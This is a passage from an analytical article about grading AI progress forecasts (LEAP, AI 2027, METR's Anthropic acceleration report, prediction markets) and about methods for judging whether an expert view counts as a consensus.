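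If the claims hold up, they came 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054. That median still allowed for some chance of an earlier date. If the chance was the same every year, 50% by 2054 implies about 4% by September 2026. The researchers would then have given about 4% to something that happened, which is a serious miss but only a single one.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems covered 2027, 2030 and 2040. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, about a year before OpenAI's claim (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, the median expert's 60% forecast for 2040 will have a squared error of 0.16. That looks respectable, but the proof came 14 years before the 2040 deadline, so the 2027 forecasts are a much better test of whether anyone expected a solution so soon. Todd's estimate for December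 2027 was 7%, which he calls "woefully off".

That 7% was close to the historical rate. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven problems in 2000, and one was solved in the next 25 years. At that rate, the chance that a human or machine would solve another in the 28 months to December 2027 was about 9%. A forecaster had to believe that AI had made this history irrelevant to go much higher. But one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on, as the interviewer points out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

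Todd doubted this because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. His doubt was reasonable, and there was little evidence either way. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy". But thousands of people make public predictions about AI, so a few were bound to be right about mathematics, and one success doesn't show that Schmidt had a better method.

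### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters and the public furthest off, AI experts somewhat closer, and only company leaders mostly too optimistic. He chose which questions to include, and he is one of the forecasters he scores. He says that three of his own five formal forecasts were inside his stated ranges and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. But the finding that AI progressed faster than expected supports his March 2025 argument that AGI might arrive by 2030.

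A bigger problem is that Todd wrote his article in October 2026, when many of the forecasts he covered still had until the end of the year. A benchmark score can prove a forecast too low as early as May, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the deadline. An early count of misses will therefore include a larger share of underestimates than a count in January. For example, Todd says his own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may have been too optimistic, but it couldn't yet count as a miss.

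His errors and other people's also overlap, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue all depend on how good the same few models are. The errors in several tables may all reflect the single fact that forecasters underestimated the models of 2026.

The evidence for the claim about superforecasters comes mainly from the 2022 tournament. In LEAP, superforecasters' predictions were usually close to the experts', and their median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts' median.

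Respondents to AI Digest's survey are also an exception to "almost everyone", because their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were good overall. But they too underestimated revenue by about half, so Todd's conclusion is better supported for revenue than for benchmarks.

### Predictions that came too early

People who make bold public predictions about AI have often made the opposite error, expecting events too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 such predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and in four of those the predicted event hadn't happened in time. The other was a correct prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. The grades also depend on how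 the site turns each remark into a testable claim.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't directly test his claim about accuracy, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did.

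*Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk writing in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The ledger counts this as a flat prediction. An event can become increasingly likely and still be improbable, but few readers would have taken Musk to mean that it probably wouldn't happen. The ledger counts the prediction as a miss because AI at the end of 2025 still failed at many things that people do easily.

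The ledger also lists two predictions for 2025 as missed. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. Amodei may have been wrong only about the timing. His own company, Anthropic, says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, though few companies are as keen to use AI for programming.

Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction roughly fits that rule. Hinton's is harder to judge, because tripling his five years gives 2031, and the rule can't be shown wrong before then. The most dramatic predictions are also still open, so the record so far mostly covers the leaders' smaller claims. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost all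 things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI during President Trump's second term.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of unusually fast progress towards AGI, in April 2025. It gives dates for its events, which makes its predictions more detailed to check. One of the central events is the arrival of AI systems that program better than people. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the forecast behind that event and gives it a substantial chance of happening by the end of 2027.

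Todd, citing the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The project was assessing its own scenario, but it found that the scenario was too fast. If the pace stayed at 80%, an event that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen in August 2028. At 70%, it would happen in early 2029.

Revenue is an exception. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

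The scenario's writers should have expected some delay, because they described the course of events they thought most likely rather than a median forecast, with equal chances of faster and slower progress. When a project can run a few months early or many years late, the most likely date comes before the median. The grade also covers only the scenario's opening, before AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. A forecaster who thinks that step will fail or make little difference can still agree that the first 18 months were nearly on schedule.

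Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have revised their timelines in both directions. Eli Lifland lengthened his in May 2025 after receiving feedback. By early 2026, the group said AI programming had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, and it shortened some of its estimates.

### Whether to correct future forecasts

Because forecasters have underestimated AI, it makes sense to adjust a new forecast towards faster progress when the cause of the old error is known and still affects the new forecast. For example, if a panel's median for a benchmark assumes a straight line, or a growth rate that ended two years ago, it is reasonable to recalculate it with the recent trend and the right curve.

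Adding a fixed correction is riskier, because forecasters learn. Suppose a panel assumed that time horizons would double every seven months when the real figure was four, and the following year the panel switches to four. A reader who still applies last year's correction will assume a doubling time of about 2.3 months. Starting from a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April, that reader would forecast about 19 hours for December instead of 6.4.

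LEAP's members seem to be adjusting. In 2025 and 2026 they forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among members who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half in nine months. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

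Correcting for the most recent error can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research lowered his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15% in response to that year's progress. A later post on Redwood's blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes the newer models Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 as significantly above expectations, and Opus 4.6 as again above expectations. Each revision was a sensible response to the evidence, but the first lowered the forecast just before it needed to rise.

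Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on what people are forecasting. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. In AI Digest's survey, people overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Raising every forecast because people had underestimated progress on mathematics tests would have made the forecasts that were already too high worse.

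There is even less reason to apply one to the date of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

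## How to judge whether a view is consensus

A view can be widespread among experts and still be wrong. Most members of LEAP, for example, expected lower mathematics scores than AI soon reached. Philosophers and survey researchers have studied how to find out whether a view is widespread, which takes different evidence from finding out whether it is correct. They have worked mainly on claims about the present, but some of their rules also apply to forecasts.

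### What other fields require

Researchers can agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or face a common opponent. In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that agreement is a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gave three conditions for that. The researchers must mean the same thing by their words and apply the same standards of evidence, which he calls social calibration. Their agreement must appear to rest on several kinds of evidence. They must also be varied enough that no single interest or background could account for the agreement.

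Another philosopher, Peter Vickers, wanted a rule for identifying science that later discoveries won't overturn. In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he required that at least 95% of the relevant scientists be willing to state the claim as a fact, and that their community be large, international and diverse.

Delphi studies use a lower threshold. Specialists answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds, and after each round the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers so they can revise their own. Medical researchers often use the method to write guidelines. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that 98 claimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Among those that used a percentage, the median threshold was 75%. The threshold means little if organisers choose it after seeing the answers. People who move towards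 the group's view between rounds may be copying it, as Metaculus users can, so late agreement is weaker evidence than early agreement.

Vickers's 95% threshold suits questions that already have an answer. For example, mathematicians could reach it on whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct. But nobody can state as fact that an AI will solve another Millennium problem by 2030, and a specialist who did so would be showing poor judgment, no matter how many colleagues did the same.

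Forecasters can agree on a probability instead. In the invented Panel A from earlier, all five members put the chance of a test score above 75 between 20% and 26%. They agree that such a score is unlikely but possible, so a reporter would be wrong to call them divided. Consensus that a matter is uncertain may be the most common kind among experts on AI.

When a forecast makes a claim about a probability, the Delphi threshold of 75% agreement is a sensible convention. Miller's conditions help to decide whether that agreement is evidence that the claim is correct.

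### A test in eight steps

The order matters, because measuring the spread of opinion is pointless if people understood the claim differently.

1. Write out the exact claim, with its deadline, its condition and the probability that counts as agreeing. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" might become "the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 is above 50%". If the forecast is conditional and the event can't happen without the condition, multiply the two probabilities. For LEAP's median views, this turned 50% into 40%.

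2. Name the group, and give the number of people who answered out of the number invited. In the AI Impacts survey, "AI researchers" means 1,580 people, from 19,874 invitations. A market has no such fraction.

3. Find the share of the group that holds the claim. The nine specialists' median of 30% gave no hint that four of them were at 80% or higher. For a share s among n randomly chosen people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). If 75% of 103 people agree, that is 8 points either way.

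4. Measure the spread, usually with the range that holds the middle half of the answers. To compare two groups, pick one person from each and see how often the first expects more. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means half of all pairs, that is 58%, so in about four pairs out of ten the member of the public expected at least as much progress as the expert.

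5. Check whether people formed their opinions independently. The statistic is the one used earlier for bots, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The correlation ρ is rarely known, but it is often possible to count how many people would still hold the view if one particular report turned out to be wrong.

6. Ask who is missing and who has a stake. Suppose 80% of respondents agree, but only 10% of the people invited replied. The majority disappears if fewer than 47% of the people who stayed silent agree, since 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.47 is about 0.5. Then recalculate the share without anyone who gains from the answer.

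7. Count the days since people answered, and look at how far the same figure has moved over a similar period in the past.

8. Compare the answers to different fair wordings. If 80% agree under one wording and 40% under another, the consensus is about the wording.

Few published figures come with enough detail for all eight. Where the share is unknown, "the median expert" or "the market price" is the accurate phrase, because it is a weaker claim than "consensus".

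### Dates that look comparable

The newest date in the table below is from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by six forecasters writing for the AI Futures Project. Their milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Source | What has to happen | Condition | Who answered, and when | Figure |
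|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has developed AGI | None | Anyone who trades; prices quoted by The Information | 11–15% chance in the following year |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system meets four requirements, and someone announces it | None | About 1,800 volunteers, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | A harder list, including assembling a model car | None | Volunteers, July 2026 | October 2032 |
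| LEAP | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The panel agrees on this before 2100 | Selected experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 1,580 published researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | None | The same survey | 2098 |
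| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Six forecasters, November 2026 | 2027 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2098. To see how much of that gap is disagreement, compare figures that differ in only one respect.

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, so the 56-year gap between them reflects differences between the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

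Different groups can give similar forecasts for the same milestone. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, three years earlier than the date the experts gave. This suggests that the choice of group affects the forecast less than the choice of question does, at least for those two groups.

When two forecasts differ in both the people and the milestone, it can help to check whether reaching one milestone implies reaching the other. The AI Futures forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That milestone is harder than LEAP's, because AI that outperforms the top experts generally outperforms the 90th percentile too. Each AI Futures forecaster should therefore give LEAP's milestone at least as high a chance by the same date. The LEAP experts' median answers imply only about 40% by 2050. The difference in definitions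 can't explain this gap, because the harder milestone should not arrive earlier. The panel might take a few years to recognise AGI, and it answered before the evidence that changed the AI Futures group's forecasts, but neither seems enough to account for more than two decades. The two groups really disagreed about timing, at least in the spring of 2026.

The review, from the research organisation RAND, similarly concludes that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often disagree widely about timelines. Language models drafted most of the text, which human researchers then checked and revised, so the review is best treated as a summary of other work.

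The review also argues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. It calls these methods independent, but a Metaculus user can read a survey and a computing-power model before entering a forecast, and everyone sees the same AI releases. The shift isn't universal either, since Metaculus's median date for the weaker system moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026.

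### How a forecast aged in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

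The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on a little-known news site, says that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

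METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but it listed reasons to doubt the size of the effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

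Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. He defends the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

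Five days after the report, the AI Futures forecasters published their new dates and named METR's work as the biggest single source for the change. In their reading, AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's figures give about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives only 1.32.

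Their forecasts changed quickly. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project and was then its most bullish forecaster, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was around 2030, according to a post of his quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. By 10 November, all six forecasters thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, about three years earlier than Lifland's August median.

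The group's forecasts had changed direction before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its scenario, and that other members had later dates. In April 2026 his median for an "automated coder", which replaces software engineers but not researchers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at 65% of the scenario's, a figure they later raised to 75%. In November the group estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures describe different milestones and measures, so they don't form a single series, but anyone who quoted one needed to give its date.

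The November revision may have been too large. Under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by then. To move from 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, to even odds, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. The evidence was redacted and had several interpretations, so it may not be that strong. But the 4% came from a model, and the forecasters could reasonably decide that the model had been wrong from the start. They looked for the fault and said they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

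The forecasters also tried several methods. A simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Projecting the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. Running their existing model and keeping only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027, and the date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

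Several dates cluster around 2027, but they are not fully independent evidence because many of the methods used Anthropic's data or METR's estimate of it. If that estimate is too high, the dates from those methods are probably all too early.

Every other figure in the table whose date is known predates METR's report, so none of them can show whether traders, Metaculus users or LEAP members also changed their minds. No forecasts on those AGI questions from after 5 November have been found. A reporter who compared the 2027 date with Metaculus's 2028 or LEAP's 2050 in late November would be comparing a forecast by people who had seen the report with forecasts made before it came out.

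Opinions differed among people who had seen the report. Mowshowitz thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that the results didn't surprise him and that he made only minor changes to his forecasts, because the companies had been describing the same trend for months. But the report did surprise Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team, which hadn't expected much acceleration.

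Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, which gave critics more evidence. That doesn't contradict a doubling at Anthropic, but it means that "AI progress has doubled" is too broad.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that on real tasks inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training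 compute wasn't the cause, but "other inputs" can include more than training compute.

Naam's numbers and METR's can both be right. An assistant that often fails on a 30-minute task can still save a researcher hours each day, and METR found that most of the help took this form. The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will go from assisting researchers to replacing them, and neither set of numbers measures that directly.

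### A company at 96 cents to lead a leaderboard

Suppose a contract on one company having the "best AI model" trades at 96 cents a week before the end of a month. The exact claim is that the company's model will have the top score on Arena's text table, with style control off, at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. The group whose views the price reflects is everyone who has traded the contract.

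A price is normally weak evidence of how many people agree, but a price of 96 cents on the dollar is an exception. On Manski's assumptions, the average belief, weighted by money, must be between 92% and 99.8% (0.96² and 2 × 0.96 − 0.96²). If traders have logarithmic utility, the weighted average is exactly 96%. In that case, at most 8% of the money can belong to people who put the chance at 50% or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 96% even if everyone else were certain. Under either assumption, nearly all the money belongs to people who put the chance above 50%.

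The market price weights traders' views by the money behind them, and one large account could hold most of that money. The traders also aren't independent, since they all look at Arena's public leaderboard. This matters less than usual because the leaderboard is what they are forecasting, and relying on it is reasonable as long as they remember that the rankings can change. A rival's launch or a change in how Arena counts votes could still upset the forecast, and an employee at the rival company may already know about the launch.

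The claim holds only as worded. Another company might lead with style control on, and a price on Arena's ranking doesn't show whether AI researchers think the favoured company's model is the best. The 96-cent price shows that traders' money strongly favours one outcome in that ranking, but it isn't evidence of a consensus about which company has the best AI.

### An AI researcher that replaces human ones in 2027

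All six AI Futures forecasters agree with this claim, assuming no deliberate slowdown. But they work on the same project and published their forecasts in one post, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, the six would count as 1.2 independent forecasters. They also have a non-financial stake in the answer, because they are known for the AI 2027 scenario and want an industry-wide pause, which is easier to argue for if the date is early.

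The circle around them is also small. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who both voiced alarm that month, are married to each other. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people who work there, and one co-author of its report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. These connections make several alarmed statements within a few weeks weaker evidence than the same statements from people who don't know one another, though they don't make METR's estimate wrong. Even in this community, according to Mother Jones, the prevailing view was that the most extreme risks were more likely to be years away than months.

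A wider group answered a related question a month earlier. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives their answers on "recursive self-improvement", in which a system helps to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement:

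| When AI will be able to do this | Share |
|---|---|
| It already can | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 21.4% |
| In 3 to 25 years | 35.0% |
| Never | 2.9% |
| Everything else | 14.5% |

The first two answers together make up 47.6%. That is roughly the most support the 2027 claim could have had in this poll, because anyone who expected AI to replace human researchers by the end of 2027 should also have expected self-improvement within two years. The true support was probably lower, because a quarter of respondents said self-improvement already existed, and many of them must have meant something milder than AI that makes human researchers unnecessary. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even the top of the range, 57%, is well short of the Delphi threshold.

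The poll has serious limits. Playtech reports no response rate. Only 21.4% of respondents were from North America, where most of the leading AI companies are based, compared with 43.7% from Europe and 26.2% from Asia. Respondents worked in many fields and answered before METR's report. Playtech warns that the results don't represent a scientific consensus.

The same poll also shows how a reporter can produce a majority by combining answers. Playtech's article leads with the finding that almost 40% of researchers wanted the development of advanced AI to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently on the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both are right, because 39.2% wanted it slower and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. But the combined 54.9% has a margin of error of nearly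 10 points, so the poll can't establish that a majority of AI researchers want development slowed or halted.

The 2027 claim is therefore unanimous in one small team and unsupported as a consensus anywhere else. It could still come true.

### AGI before 2100

The evidence of agreement is better here, and the people who agree are more varied. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, so at least half of the experts gave 80% or more. Based on the median alone, the share who thought it more likely than not could be anything from half to all of them.

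The Cybernews poll directly reports the share of researchers who gave each answer. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so 66% expected it by about 2031. Another 3.9% said it was impossible, and the other 30.1% gave later dates or other answers. The share who expected AGI this century was therefore between 66% and 96%, and may well have passed the 75% threshold.

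Other wordings weaken the result. AI Impacts' date for tasks is well before 2100, but its date for occupations was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey. With the occupations wording, "AGI is more likely than not before 2100" would have failed in 2023 and barely passed in 2024. The claim therefore depends on what "AGI" means, although the dates come from averaged probabilities and don't show what share of researchers agreed.

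A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2085 agree that it will arrive this century, but they would probably give a government very different advice. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be. Most of the surveyed experts leaned towards AGI this century, but there was no similar agreement on the decade or on how it would happen.

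### Reporting the three claims

These sentences keep the claim, the group and the date together. The company, price and date in the first are invented.

- "On 23 June, Polymarket traders were paying 96 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Company X has the top-scoring model on Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off, at noon Eastern time on 30 June."
- "In November 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied heavily on a METR report from which Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and at least one prominent commentator who had read it put the chance below 50%."
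- "In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Surveys of researchers show wide disagreement about the decade."
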